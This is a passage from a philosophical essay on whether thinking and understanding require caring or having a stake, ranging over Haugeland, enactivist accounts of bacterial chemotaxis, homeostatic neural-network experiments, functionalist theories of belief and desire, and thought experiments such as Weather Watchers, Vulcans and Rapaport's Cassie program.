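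The argument requires concern for getting things right, which is not yet concern for the good life. A bookkeeper may lie awake over a discrepancy of forty pounds without ever wondering whether bookkeeping is a good way to spend a life. Haugeland does see a connection. In a passage Lemelin quotes, he asks who a scientist is, professionally, if her specialty dies. Honesty about the evidence may force her to give up the work she has built her life around. But she could accept that loss because she couldn't bear to publish something false, without having any view about how her life should go as a whole.

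The argument is also about science. McManus finds Haugeland's attempt to extend it to carpentry very brief and not obviously compelling, and reading a story about a rat is at least as far from testing a theory as carpentry is. Still, reading involves something like the everyday sort of responsibility. Somebody who first takes Khoja to be a clever man playing a joke has to change his mind at the end, and he would be a poor reader if he didn't care whether his interpretation fitted the words. This caring is real, but much more modest than the kind the 1979 essay required.

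### Does commitment already need aboutness?

A critic could object that the later argument is circular. Astronomers who refuse to tolerate a conflict between Newton's theory and their observations have to recognise that conflict, which exists only if the theory and the observations are about the same planet. Commitment is also directed at something, such as learning the truth about Mercury. So commitment seems to involve aboutness already, in which case it can't be what makes aboutness possible.

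Haugeland might answer that the two arise together, with neither coming first. Lemelin takes this view of understanding and having a world. Mutual dependence isn't a problem in itself, since nobody can buy a house unless somebody else sells it. But then commitment doesn't explain how anything comes to be about anything, which is what Haugeland set out to explain. A functionalist could agree that mature human thought always involves commitment, and then explain both by their causal roles.

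He could instead say that commitment builds on the simpler aboutness that animals have. A child would perceive and want things much as a dog does, and would later learn to hold her beliefs to a standard. This removes the circle and fits what Haugeland says about the distinctively human kind of intentionality, but it also means that much aboutness doesn't require responsibility.

Or commitment might begin as a skill. Haugeland argues, in Haugeland and Pagondiotis, that much of people's grasp of the world, such as knowing how to knit or ride a bicycle, has no intellectual content. Perhaps self-correction could exist as a skill of this kind before anybody had thoughts about objects. But a mere habit of self-correction is hard to distinguish from the goal-directedness of a thermostat, unless the person already cares about getting things right.

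McManus raises a related problem about the collapse of a theory. According to Haugeland, scientists can make sense of their observations only by relying on the theory they are testing. If the observations refute the theory, they also remove the grounds for trusting them, and it becomes unclear whether they showed anything, or how a later theory could make better sense of them. The case of Mercury suggests that Haugeland exaggerated this dependence. Physicists after 1915 still accepted the old observations of the planet, because recording the position of a bright dot at a given time does not rely on every part of Newton's theory. Haugeland admitted that it was "a difficult and vexing problem" to say how the objects of Newton's physics relate to those of Einstein's.

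### A standard that most people miss

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith applied a similar view to AI in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which is deliberate thought by someone committed to the world and responsible for getting it right. A system that only reckons may label photographs of foxes very reliably. But to judge that a fox is in the garden, it would have to grasp that the fox is out there and may differ from the picture, and care about the difference.

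Pamuk objects that most humans don't meet this standard. People pass on rumours without checking them, hold beliefs they half know to be incompatible, and defend pet theories until they die. If understanding required judgment in Smith's sense, many people would understand very little of what they say.

Smith presents judgment as an ideal to which we should hold human thinking. But people can fall short of this ideal and still understand, so a machine's lack of judgment doesn't show that it fails to understand. It would be safer to require only the capacity for responsibility. A man who believes every rumour he hears still has that capacity, since his friends can sensibly blame him for believing them, and he would probably check a rumour about his own house. This answer works for lazy adults but less well for small children, who follow simple stories long before anyone would hold them responsible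 for their beliefs.

Haugeland answers differently. He requires readiness to give up a whole theory only "at least sometimes and in some people", so on his view most people don't need to meet the standard themselves. A chemistry student can talk about electrons by relying on a discipline whose best members would abandon the theory if they had to. But if relying on others is enough, Haugeland needs to explain why the person who relies on them has to care about anything.

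### Love, and answering to other people

Two contributors to *Giving a Damn*, a 2017 collection of essays on Haugeland, tried to develop his account. According to Pedersen's review, one of them, Joseph Rouse, starts from Haugeland's claim that "love is the mark of the human". Animals perceive things in terms of what they want from them, which Rouse calls narcissistic intentionality. People do the same much of the time, but they can also love something, and so let it change them and their sense of what is possible. A man who buys a dog to guard his yard may at first notice only whether it barks at strangers. If he comes to love it, he will start to notice what frightens it and what it enjoys, including things that are of no use to him. Rouse connects this openness with a scientist's readiness to give up an understanding that no longer fits the things she studies.

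Love can also keep people from seeing the truth. A mother may still not accept that her son stole the money after a detective who feels nothing for him has found out. Rouse could reply that he doesn't mean the kind of love that makes people ignore evidence. But then what matters is openness to how things are, and the detective has that without any love.

Bennett Helm, who links caring to emotion, thinks Haugeland left out other people. If a person's own commitments settle what counts as a mistake, he can escape any criticism by adopting different commitments. Helm's example is someone who makes up new rules for what chess pieces can do, and so redefines what the pieces are. According to Pedersen, Helm concludes that objective truth requires a community whose members hold one another responsible for their beliefs.

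This correction suits language well, since nobody can change what "rat" means in English by privately deciding to use it for hats. It is more questionable as a condition on thought. A botanist alone on an island might discover that she had misidentified a fern and correct her mistake, though nobody would ever hold her to account. Helm could reply that she learned her standards from other people, but that may only explain how she acquired them, unless Davidson is right that objective thought requires a second thinker. A community can also agree on something false and hold its members to it for centuries. So people must be committed to getting the objects themselves right as well as being answerable to one another, and Helm's proposal can only supplement Haugeland's.

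### Does caring change what understanding is?

In defending the idea, Lemelin goes back to the 1979 essay and reads it alongside Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher whose *Being and Time* (1927) strongly influenced both Dreyfus and Haugeland. Heidegger used the word "care" (*Sorge*), in a sense much broader than affection or worry, for the basic structure of human existence. People find themselves in circumstances they did not choose, are busy with what is in front of them, and understand themselves in terms of what they might become.

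Lemelin matches this structure of past, present and future to the first three kinds of holism. Common sense is an inheritance from the past, the fixed rules of a game hold in an unchanging present, and following a plot means anticipating what will happen. In his view, existential holism unites these in a being whose own existence matters to it. He adds that such a being must be able to face the possibility that its whole way of making sense of things will fail. This condition is very demanding, and Pamuk's objection applies to it at least as strongly as to Smith's.

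Lemelin then contrasts two views of how caring relates to understanding. On the additive view, a person and a machine can share an ability to deal with text, and the person has something extra, such as a sense of self. On the transformative view, which he defends, caring changes the ability throughout, so the person and the machine don't share it. He adapts the distinction from Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason makes human perception a different kind of perception from that of animals, rather than being added on top of animal perception.

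If this is right, we can't tell from a machine's good answers whether it understands. A functionalist may want to say that machines and people who answer questions about a story both understand it, though by different means, just as aeroplanes and birds both fly. Lemelin replies that matching outputs don't show that the underlying capacities are the same. He argues that language models don't understand at all, because they don't have a world in which things could show up for them as things.

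Boyle's comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Lemelin's. Boyle denies only that animals perceive in the way people do, not that they perceive. By analogy, a reader that cared about nothing would understand a story differently from one that cared. Lemelin needs a separate argument to show that the uncaring reader wouldn't understand it at all.

Lemelin's main argument is that caring makes things available to think about. In his example, a biologist studying cell division has to attend closely to what she observes and to the norms of her discipline, and doing so is bound up with her goals, her self-esteem and her life with other people. This is a good description of a biologist who loves her work, but a colleague who is bored by cells and looks down the microscope only because he is paid to can also see the cell divide. Lemelin could fairly reply that the colleague is still capable of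 caring, and that he cares about his salary, but caring about a salary doesn't explain how he can recognise a dividing cell.

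## Must things be good or bad for a creature before it can think about anything?

Some philosophers think the ability to think about things comes from having a good of one's own. On their view, a creature can have thoughts without a commitment to truth or a sense of who it is, but only if things can go well or badly for it. A biologist who cares only about his salary can still see a cell divide. He meets this condition because he can starve or catch a fever, and the cell he is watching meets it too.

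### How sugar becomes food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, swims by turning long filaments. It moves roughly straight when they turn one way, and tumbles until it faces a random direction when they turn the other way. As Hazelbauer (2012) explains in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the cell's receptors in effect compare a chemical's concentration now with its concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration of a sugar is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the sugar even though it cannot steer.

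The enactivist Evan Thompson uses a bacterium as an example. In a passage that Villalobos and Ward (2015) quote in *Living Systems*, he says that sucrose really is present in the cell's surroundings, but that it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. A cell with different enzymes might have no use for the same molecule. In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson (2011) thinks that living beings in general bring forth significance by interacting with their environments. Enactivists call this sense-making.

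The philosopher Hans Jonas had already argued that metabolism gives living things a stake in what happens. A stone lasts if nothing disturbs it, but a bacterium lasts only as long as it keeps replacing the matter it is made of. It doesn't depend on any particular molecules, only on a steady supply of new ones. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) quotes Jonas's conclusion about the organism: "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) combines this idea with autopoiesis, the theory that living things produce their own components, and describes the organism as "an autonomous center of concern".

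But a cell either produces itself or is dead, so the theory explains why death is bad for a cell but not why a hungry cell is worse off than a well-fed one. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself when its state drifts towards the limits of what it can survive.

Barandiaran and Egbert used a simulated cell to define better and worse states more precisely. The cell is viable, precarious or terminal, depending on its internal state and the food around it. A viable cell will survive if its surroundings stay the same, a precarious cell will die unless they improve, and a terminal cell will die whatever happens. The model calculates how much extra food would save a precarious cell, and so determines whether the cell is moving in the right direction. One simulated cell moved in the wrong direction twice and still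 survived. Both moves were mistakes by a standard that comes from the conditions of the cell's own survival.

### From having a stake to having thoughts

The argument that aboutness requires a stake runs roughly as follows:

1. A state is about something only if it can get that thing wrong.
2. Getting something wrong means falling short of a standard.
3. A standard comes either from somebody else's purposes, as with a thermostat, or from the good of the thing itself.
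4. Somebody else's purposes can supply only derived aboutness.
5. So only things with a good of their own have original aboutness.

Defenders of teleosemantics reject the third step because they think natural selection also sets standards. Barandiaran and Egbert reply for the enactivists that selection favoured a trait because the trait was already doing something for the organism.

The American philosopher Mark Okrent also starts from living things, but he requires more than metabolism for thought. In *Rational Animals* (2007), he argues that an animal's behaviour can have goals even if the animal has no beliefs or desires. Beliefs and desires are needed to explain behaviour only when an individual does something new and flexible that makes sense as a means to its goals. For example, a crow bends a wire into a hook and uses it to lift food out of a tube. It is hard to explain this without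 supposing that she wants the food and takes the hook to be a way of getting it. According to Okrent, the contents of beliefs and desires come, in the first instance, from their role in explanations of this kind. This lets him hold that thought grows out of goal-directed life without attributing beliefs to bacteria.

The philosopher Charles Taylor defends a related claim about agents in *The Concept of a Person* (1985). He thinks that agents are beings for whom things have significance. Many people suppose instead that agents are distinguished by how well they represent their surroundings and work out what to do, which would make a good chess computer a promising candidate. Like Boden, Taylor traces a machine's purposes to the people who make or use it, whereas an animal's purposes are its own.

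Taylor's condition requires more than having a good. Drought is bad for a geranium, but it would be odd to say that drought has significance for it. Barrett complains that Weber and Varela's notion of value is highly ambiguous, and that later work on adaptivity did not clear this up. Weber and Varela's phrase "center of concern" suggests something that cares, but the argument from metabolism shows at most that an organism has a good. Taylor's claim is also about agency. If nothing had significance for a system, it would not be an agent in his sense, but showing that it could not think about anything would take a further argument.

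### Swimming towards useless sugar

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments that tested whether bacteria swim towards chemicals because the chemicals benefit them. Many biologists believed that the cells sensed the energy they got from their food. Adler put a thin glass tube of a chemical into a drop of liquid full of *E. coli* (his paper is reproduced in part in Lecuit 2021, *Cellular Motility*). After an hour he took the tube out, washed the outside and spread its contents on a plate. The next day he counted the colonies to find out how many bacteria had swum in.

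Adler used two mutant strains that could not metabolise the sugar galactose. One had a mutation in each of the three genes for the enzymes required, and the other lacked all three. Both strains were still strongly attracted to galactose. Normal bacteria ignored glycerol, although they can live on it as their only source of carbon and energy. They swam towards the amino acid serine but not towards pyruvate, which they readily use and which is one of the first things they make from serine. Adler concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves. In Hazelbauer's words, Adler had shown that the response was "independent of benefit".

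Whether the mutants were making a mistake depends on what the receptor's signal means. If it means that food is nearby, it was false. If it means only that galactose is nearby, it was true, and the mutants were unlucky to be drawn to something useless. Or it may mean nothing, and the receptor just responds to a chemical.

Suppose a diabetic woman whose blood sugar is falling drinks a can of diet cola. She has made a mistake if she believed it contained sugar, but not if she just likes the taste. Her other behaviour usually shows which. If she believed it had sugar, she will probably put her glucose tablets away and be surprised when she still feels shaky ten minutes later. In the mutant, the signal from the galactose receptor makes the cell tumble less often, and the cell adjusts to the signal if it persists. Nothing in this response distinguishes galactose as food from galactose as a chemical.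 The simplest description is therefore that the receptor tracks a chemical, and adding that it means "food" explains nothing more about what the cell does.

An enactivist could insist that the mutants were mistaken because they were searching for food in the wrong place. But if a sugar is food only in relation to the cell's own metabolism, then galactose is not food for these mutants, and their metabolism can't be what makes the signal mean "food". A more natural explanation is that the signal means "food" because galactose fed the mutants' ancestors. That may well be right, but it explains the meaning by the history of selection, not by what is at stake for the cell now.

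Barandiaran and Egbert recognise part of this problem. They say that a system can follow a norm "blindly", when the processes that make something good for it do not influence the mechanism that moves it. They think full agency may require those processes and that mechanism to be connected.

Some bacteria are attracted to a chemical only if they can metabolise it. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, describe evidence from *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium. It isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble its usual attractants if it cannot metabolise them. If an experimenter blocks its metabolism of one attractant, it is no longer attracted to that chemical but is still attracted to the others. Even in *E. coli*, attraction depends more on benefit than Adler thought, since later researchers saw it swim towards glycerol at concentrations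 similar to those he used.

Egbert and colleagues then simulated cells with no receptors. A product of each cell's metabolism made it more likely to tumble, so hungry cells wandered about while well-fed ones tumbled on the spot. This was enough for the cells to collect around food. When the researchers added a chemical that stopped the cells from using one of two foods, the cells drifted away from that food and stayed near the other. They also moved away from a poison, because it slowed their metabolism, which made them wander again.

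Whether something is good for these cells affects where they go, which makes it harder to find a case where they are wrong about food. A useless sugar can attract bacteria whose movements don't depend on benefit, but it doesn't fool these cells, because they respond to what the sugar does for them. Something that fed a cell at first and killed it later might still lead it astray, but the cell would be responding to the present state of its metabolism, and it would not be getting that wrong.

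### Being good for a cell and being about something

Villalobos and Ward object that the bacterium's selective interactions with its surroundings don't show that it is directed at anything. A candle flame needs oxygen, but not nitrogen or argon, to keep burning. Nobody concludes from this that the flame seeks oxygen or that oxygen appears valuable to it.

An enactivist can answer with Di Paolo's adaptivity. When oxygen runs low, the flame shrinks and goes out, whereas a bacterium short of food may do something that makes it more likely to survive. Adaptivity does distinguish the two, but it is not enough for aboutness. If Joan cuts her hand badly, her blood vessels narrow and keep her blood pressure from falling too far. This is good for her and helps keep her alive, but she need not be thinking about her blood pressure, and it would be strange to say that her blood vessels are.

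Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo go further and reject the enactivists' talk of norms. They argue that dispositions, meaning what a thing tends to do in given conditions, can explain some living processes better. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they add that attributing norms to agents without a social life is deeply paradoxical. Their proposal about dispositions fits Adler's mutants well. Their claim that norms require a social life is harder to accept, because a solitary animal can surely mistake a stick for a snake.

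Survival also seems the wrong standard for truth. Suppose a mouse runs for cover whenever it hears a rustle, and there is an owl only one time in twenty. Running takes little effort, and failing to run from an owl would probably kill the mouse. Its alarms are therefore good for it, even though nineteen out of twenty are false. If an alarm were correct just because it was good for the mouse, the false alarms would be correct too.

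The enactivist might say that the mouse's alarm is about owls rather than rustling leaves because owls endanger the mouse. This is plausible, and it gives the mouse's good a role in determining what the alarm is about. But the alarm is false because there is no owl, regardless of how the mouse is affected. The enactivist would still have to show that only the mouse's good could connect the alarm with owls, which is the disputed third step.

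### Prime numbers and distant stars

Some false beliefs have no obvious connection with survival. A student who believes that 91 is a prime number is wrong, because 7 times 13 is 91, but the mistake does her no harm and she may never discover it. An astronomer may also be wrong about the temperature of a distant star.

Enactivists can hold that a thinker must have a stake in something without claiming that every belief affects her survival. They can say that language and social life then extend her thoughts to numbers and stars. Okrent similarly regards the practical rationality of language speakers as a special capacity of social animals, who can take on roles with socially sanctioned norms.

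This reply is reasonable, but it gives survival a much smaller role in explaining thought. The student's belief is wrong by the standards of arithmetic, and those standards would be the same even if mistakes about primes were good for people. Perhaps she could never have learned arithmetic without starting life as a hungry baby who wanted things from other people, but that would make her needs only a causal condition of her mathematical thought.

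Defenders who claim that having things be good or bad for you is part of what thinking is must show that a being for which nothing is good or bad could not follow the standards of arithmetic at all. They could borrow Haugeland's argument about responsibility, but that argument requires the thinker to care, and caring is more than having things be good or bad for you, which is true even of a bacterium.

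### Could a machine have something at stake?

If thought requires a stake, it might require life, or it might only require a system that has to keep itself going. Jonas's argument depends on a contrast between things that simply last and things that must act to last. Most machines are the first kind. A computer left in a cupboard for a month, for example, will usually still work. But an engineer could build a robot that had to find its own power and replace its own worn parts, and that permanently lost its memory whenever its battery ran out. It would not be obvious why it should matter that the robot had no cells.

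Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed machines of roughly this sort in a 2019 paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Homeostasis keeps internal states, such as temperature, within the range that life requires. Man and Damasio suggested that robots with soft, vulnerable bodies could monitor and regulate their own condition, and so acquire an equivalent of feelings that they could use to evaluate their actions. They wanted to find conditions under which a machine might care about what it does or thinks.

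Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a much simpler version of the idea with neural networks that classified images. The networks had two hidden layers, with 80 and 60 units, and were tested on handwritten digits and, separately, on pictures of clothing. At regular intervals, the network could "ingest" a digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate, which is how much it changes its connections after each example, and ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised it. The network first simulated itself on recently seen examples, once with the changed rate and once with the current one, and ingested the digit only if the changed rate gave more accurate answers.

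The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly picking two classes and swapping their labels, so that images of 0 might be labeled 9 and images of 9 labeled 0. They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted randomly, running each network 20 times.

With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly less accurate, and this held up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps, or one for every hundred digits, the constant network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The homeostatic network also raised its learning rate when swaps became more frequent, but it didn't lower the rate much when they became rare again. Man and colleagues did not compare their method with standard ways of adjusting learning rates, so the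 experiment does not show that vulnerability works better than those methods.

The network's vulnerability is also quite limited. Man and colleagues compare the network to someone who must tell coffee from beer while using both to regulate how alert he is. In their pseudocode, however, the network's guess, not the true digit, determines which way the learning rate would move. If the network mistakes a 4 for a 9, it gets the effect of a 9, as if beer woke up a man who mistook it for coffee. Errors can still lead the network to a worse learning rate, but the effect of a digit always matches the network's guess.

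A more realistic design could correct this, but the view that aboutness requires a stake would still face a harder problem. The constant network had nothing at stake, yet it classified digits slightly better than the homeostatic network when the labels stayed the same. If the homeostatic network's outputs are about digits, it is hard to see why the constant network's are not. The experiment shows that a self-regulating system can adapt better to rapid change, but it gives no reason to think that self-regulation turns mere classification into thought about digits.

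Self-maintenance is also not enough for caring. In *Who cares about a computation?* (2026), the mathematician David Spivak imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on. He thinks that tracking the servers' health, however accurately, would not be enough for the AI to care about them. Something would have to make it want them to be well, so that damage bothered it and repairing the damage was the easiest way to stop being bothered. He says he doesn't know how to specify this, but he expects somebody to build a machine that cares. If he is right, things could be good or bad for a self-maintaining machine, as they are for a geranium, without the machine caring about anything.

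In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on features of living things, so AI is unlikely to become conscious just by becoming more intelligent. He thinks that brains constantly predict the condition of the body to keep it alive, and that emotion and the experience of being a self arise from these predictions. In a living brain this regulation extends to the chemistry of individual cells, so he doubts that anyone can separate the brain's "software" from its "hardware" as they can with a computer.

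Functionalists often answer such views with a thought experiment that David Chalmers made well known. Suppose surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with chips that had the same effects on neighbouring neurons. She would behave as before, and it is hard to believe that her experience would gradually fade without her noticing. Seth replies that such chips may be impossible. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so an exact replacement would need a metabolism too. But the chips need to copy only what matters for consciousness, and a critic can fairly ask why waste disposal would matter. Every conscious being we know of is alive, but they all also descend from the same early cells on Earth, and few people think consciousness requires that ancestry. Seth presents his view as plausible rather than proven, and he allows that artificial consciousness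 becomes more likely as machines become more like brains or living things.

His argument is about consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence. It would show that thought requires life only if Searle were right that a being must be capable of consciousness to have intentional states. If Searle is wrong, a machine with no metabolism and no feelings might have thoughts about a distant star.

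## Do beliefs need desires, and is a desire enough to count as caring?

Functionalists can accept that a machine with no metabolism or feelings could think, as long as its states play the right causal roles. But many of them describe the role of belief partly in terms of desire. On their view, a machine that believed anything would also have to want something, and wanting looks like a kind of concern.

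### Solving for two unknowns

Suppose Joan believes that it is raining. That belief doesn't lead to any particular action by itself. If she wants to stay dry, she will take an umbrella, but if she was about to water the beans, she may put the can away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives a similar example, in which Jay wants to avoid Sally and hears that she will be at a party. Anyone who knows this will expect him to stay at home. If he didn't want to avoid her, they couldn't predict what he would do just from his belief that she was going.

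This was awkward for behaviourists, who hoped to define each mental state by the behaviour it tends to produce. They could not define belief without mentioning desire, or desire without mentioning belief. In the early 1970s the philosopher David Lewis showed how to define the two together without circularity, much as two equations can be solved together for two unknowns. He proposed collecting what everyone accepts about the mind, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and replacing each mental word with a variable. The result is a long statement that there are states related in certain ways to one another, to perception and to behaviour. Beliefs are whatever states occupy the belief positions in that pattern.

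Robert Stalnaker's 1984 book *Inquiry* explains belief and desire in terms of each other. To believe P is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. To desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true.

Daniel Dennett arrives at a similar view by asking how people predict one another. An observer takes what he calls the intentional stance towards something by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A chess player takes this stance towards a computer when she expects it to protect its queen. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires.

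Dennett's view seems too generous to some philosophers. Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type in an hour's conversation. Its programmers chose each reply by asking what Block's Aunt Bubbles would say. There are far too many possible conversations for anyone to build the machine, but it would talk just like Aunt Bubbles, and Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a jukebox. An observer might predict its replies by supposing that it wanted a cup of tea. A functionalist can deny that it wants one, since nothing inside it functions as a desire. The machine lacks intelligence because of how it produces its replies. Giving it a pleasant feeling with each reply wouldn't make it more intelligent, so the example doesn't support a requirement of concern.

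For Lewis, Stalnaker and Dennett, a believer must have aims, so belief involves a thin kind of concern. This concern is goal-directedness, but more elaborate than a thermostat's, since one desire can combine with many different beliefs. None of the three requires feeling or a view about how a life should go. Stalnaker's formula would fit a being whose only desire was to stack bricks. Dennett thinks the obvious desires to attribute to people are for things that are good for them, such as food, comfort and survival. But he also attributes beliefs and desires to chess computers, which don't benefit from winning.

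### What an umbrella reveals

Joan's decision about whether to take an umbrella can show how little concern this is. Suppose taking it is worth 6 to her in any weather, because it keeps her dry but is a nuisance to carry. Going without it is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Her credence in rain, *p*, is how confident she is that it will rain. Philosophers usually measure credences on a scale from 0 to 1 (Titelbaum, *Precise Credences*).

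The expected value of going without the umbrella is 10 × (1 − *p*), which weights each outcome by how likely Joan thinks it is. Taking the umbrella has a value of 6, so it is better whenever *p* is above 0.4. If Joan chooses sensibly and takes it, her credence in rain must be above 0.4.

If the umbrella is heavy and ugly, so that taking it is worth only 3, the threshold rises to 0.7. A neighbour who sees Joan leave with it can conclude that she is fairly sure of rain only if he knows how much she dislikes the umbrella. If he thinks taking it is worth 6 to her, he will underestimate how confident she must be.

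Only the proportions of the numbers matter, not their size. If the outcomes are worth 0.006, 0.010 and 0, the threshold is still 0.4. Joan's choice would be equally informative about the weather she expects whether she dreaded a soaking or found it very slightly annoying, so even the faintest preference is enough to support the inference.

But if every outcome is worth 5, both options are worth 5 whatever she thinks about the weather, so we can't infer her credence from either choice. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out in the 1920s how to measure credences from preferences. His method uses a certain outcome that Joan values exactly as much as going out without an umbrella. Her credence in a dry day is the value of that outcome minus the value of getting wet, divided by the value of staying dry without an umbrella minus the value of getting wet. In the original example,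 if she can't decide whether to take the umbrella, this gives 6 divided by 10, or 0.6, which is a credence of 0.4 in rain. If every outcome is worth 5, it gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

Joan may still have an opinion about the weather. She cares about other things, so a friend could offer her a bet on rain with a prize she wants. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) describe a harder case, a Zen monk with no preferences about anything. If credences are just patterns of preference, the monk has no credences, but it seems possible for him to think that rain is likely. In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) defends the preference-based approach and notes that many philosophers reject it because of cases like this one.

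Suppose two monks have no preferences. One has seen the black clouds and the other has been indoors all day. Neither takes an umbrella, because neither minds getting wet. Asking them whether they expect rain may not help, since they have no reason to answer truthfully, or at all. Then each suddenly wants to keep a manuscript dry while carrying it across the courtyard. The monk who saw the clouds wraps his manuscript, and the other doesn't. The monk who wrapped his learned nothing about the weather from his new desire, so the natural explanation is that he already expected rain when he had no preferences.

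A functionalist can accept this by defining belief in terms of what someone would do if he had desires. Another option extends Lewis's 1980 argument that a madman's state can be pain even if it has none of the usual causes and effects in him, because it has them in most members of his kind. Similarly, a monk's state could be a belief because the same state guides other people, who do want things. This would account for the beliefs of one monk among ordinary people, but not those of a species of monks who had never wanted anything. On either proposal, a believer can be completely indifferent, as long as his beliefs have some connection with desires that he might have had or that others do have.

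### Creatures that only watch the weather

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson tries to break the connection with action altogether. He describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground that take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, sensations, beliefs and desires, and may hope all morning for sun. But they cannot move or communicate, and they lack even the disposition to act.

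If such creatures are possible, belief cannot consist in dispositions to act. One reply is that they would act if they could. A Watcher that hoped for sun would switch on a machine for dispersing clouds if it had one, and arms to work it. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that if the conditions that trigger a disposition can be this broad, anyone with a desire will count as having a disposition to act on it. This is a good objection. A steel bar isn't fragile just because it would shatter if somebody remade it in glass. People also have everyday desires on which nobody can act. A woman may want her late grandfather to have enjoyed his last birthday, for example.

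Strawson's example is less damaging to functionalism than it might seem, since he stipulates that the Watchers have beliefs. Someone who thinks that belief requires a disposition to act will say that such creatures are impossible. But we can ask that person what the Watchers lack. A Watcher expects rain when it sees dark clouds, stops expecting it when the sky clears, and is surprised when a cloudy day stays dry. These causes and effects distinguish its expectation from a daydream about rain, which can carry on under a blue sky. None of them is an action, yet they make up most of the role that functionalists give to belief.

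But the Watchers hope for sun, so they are not an example of thought without concern. They seem to care without being goal-directed, which suggests that the higher grades of concern don't always need the lowest. To test whether belief needs even a thin concern, we have to imagine a Watcher that doesn't care what the weather does. It still expects rain when the clouds gather and is still surprised when none falls. It is hard to see why a Watcher that lost its hopes would also lose its expectations, though somebody who defines belief by action would deny that it ever had any expectations.

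### Thought without good or bad feelings

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers uses a thought experiment that tests a more demanding requirement. He imagines Vulcans, named after the unemotional people in *Star Trek* but more extreme. They are conscious, so they can see a sunset and follow a proof, but they feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or distress. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use "sentience" for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, so in their terms Vulcans are conscious but not sentient.

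A Vulcan meteorologist could look at a pressure chart, conclude that a storm was coming and explain why. There is no obvious reason to deny that she understands what she is saying. She might misjudge how frightened her neighbours will be because she doesn't know enough about them, but her forecast would still be meaningful. If caring has to involve good or bad feelings, the Vulcans are strong evidence that thought doesn't require caring.

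Chalmers allows his Vulcans to have serious goals, such as advancing science or helping those around them. A Vulcan who spent forty years studying storms would show lasting commitment, which is enough for caring on a looser definition. Helm, who regards emotions as felt evaluations, would presumably disagree. A Vulcan without commitments is therefore a better test. She wants to solve a crossword clue and, once she has solved it, to look out of the window, but she would not give anything up for either. She still has to understand the clue to solve it, so she can understand something with no more concern than a passing desire.

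Even the strongest grade of concern may not require feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a non-sentient AI system could in principle form, revise and act on what the political philosopher John Rawls called a conception of the good, which is a person's view of what is worth pursuing in life. They don't believe current systems can do this. They compare such a system to an artist devoted to her work who doesn't count her own happiness as part of her life going well. The artist does have feelings, but if they play no part in her idea of a good life, it isn't clear why holding that idea would require them.

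### Meaning as a place in a network

Other accounts of understanding don't mention desire. On an inferentialist view, which *Elenchus* (2026) outlines briefly, the meaning of a sentence consists in what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. For example, the meaning of "rain" depends partly on its links to "wet", "clouds" and "umbrella".

Someone can understand the last of these links without having the desire it depends on. "It is raining, so the street is wet" is a good inference whoever makes it, whereas "It is raining, so I'll take an umbrella" makes sense only for someone who wants to stay dry. A woman who loves getting soaked can still understand "rain" perfectly well, though she needs to know that people who want to stay dry take umbrellas.

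The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport applies this kind of view to machines in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* (2002). He argues, against Searle, that manipulating symbols can be enough for understanding. People usually explain one set of symbols by connecting it with something they already understand, but they must understand that second thing somehow too. To avoid an endless regress, Rapaport thinks, they must understand some system of symbols just by being able to work with it. He also holds that a mind can represent both a word and what the word stands for, so the connection between them is one more link inside the mind.

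His example is Cassie, a program whose mind is a network of nodes joined by labelled links. When someone tells Cassie that a thing is round, she adds a node for the thing and links it to her node for roundness. If she then learns that round things have curved surfaces, she can infer that this thing has one. The meaning of "round" for her is its position in the whole network, and it grows richer as she learns more. A fax machine transmits the same words without understanding them because it doesn't link them to anything else. A patient who carries a technical message from his doctor to his dentist does much the same.

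Critics say that nothing connects a network like this to the world. In Stevan Harnad's version of the objection, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such a system is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Rapaport accepts that Cassie has no access to the relation between her word "round" and round things outside her, but he thinks she can understand the word without that access. He cites the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who showed how to identify every station on a railway map by its connections to the others. This works if the map is irregular enough, but someone with only the lines and dots could not tell whether they showed a railway or an electrical circuit.

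The objection is serious, but concern would not answer it. Caring desperately about learning Chinese would not teach the man with the dictionary what the words mean. He needs somebody to point to a horse and say the word. A camera might do something similar for Cassie without making her care about horses.

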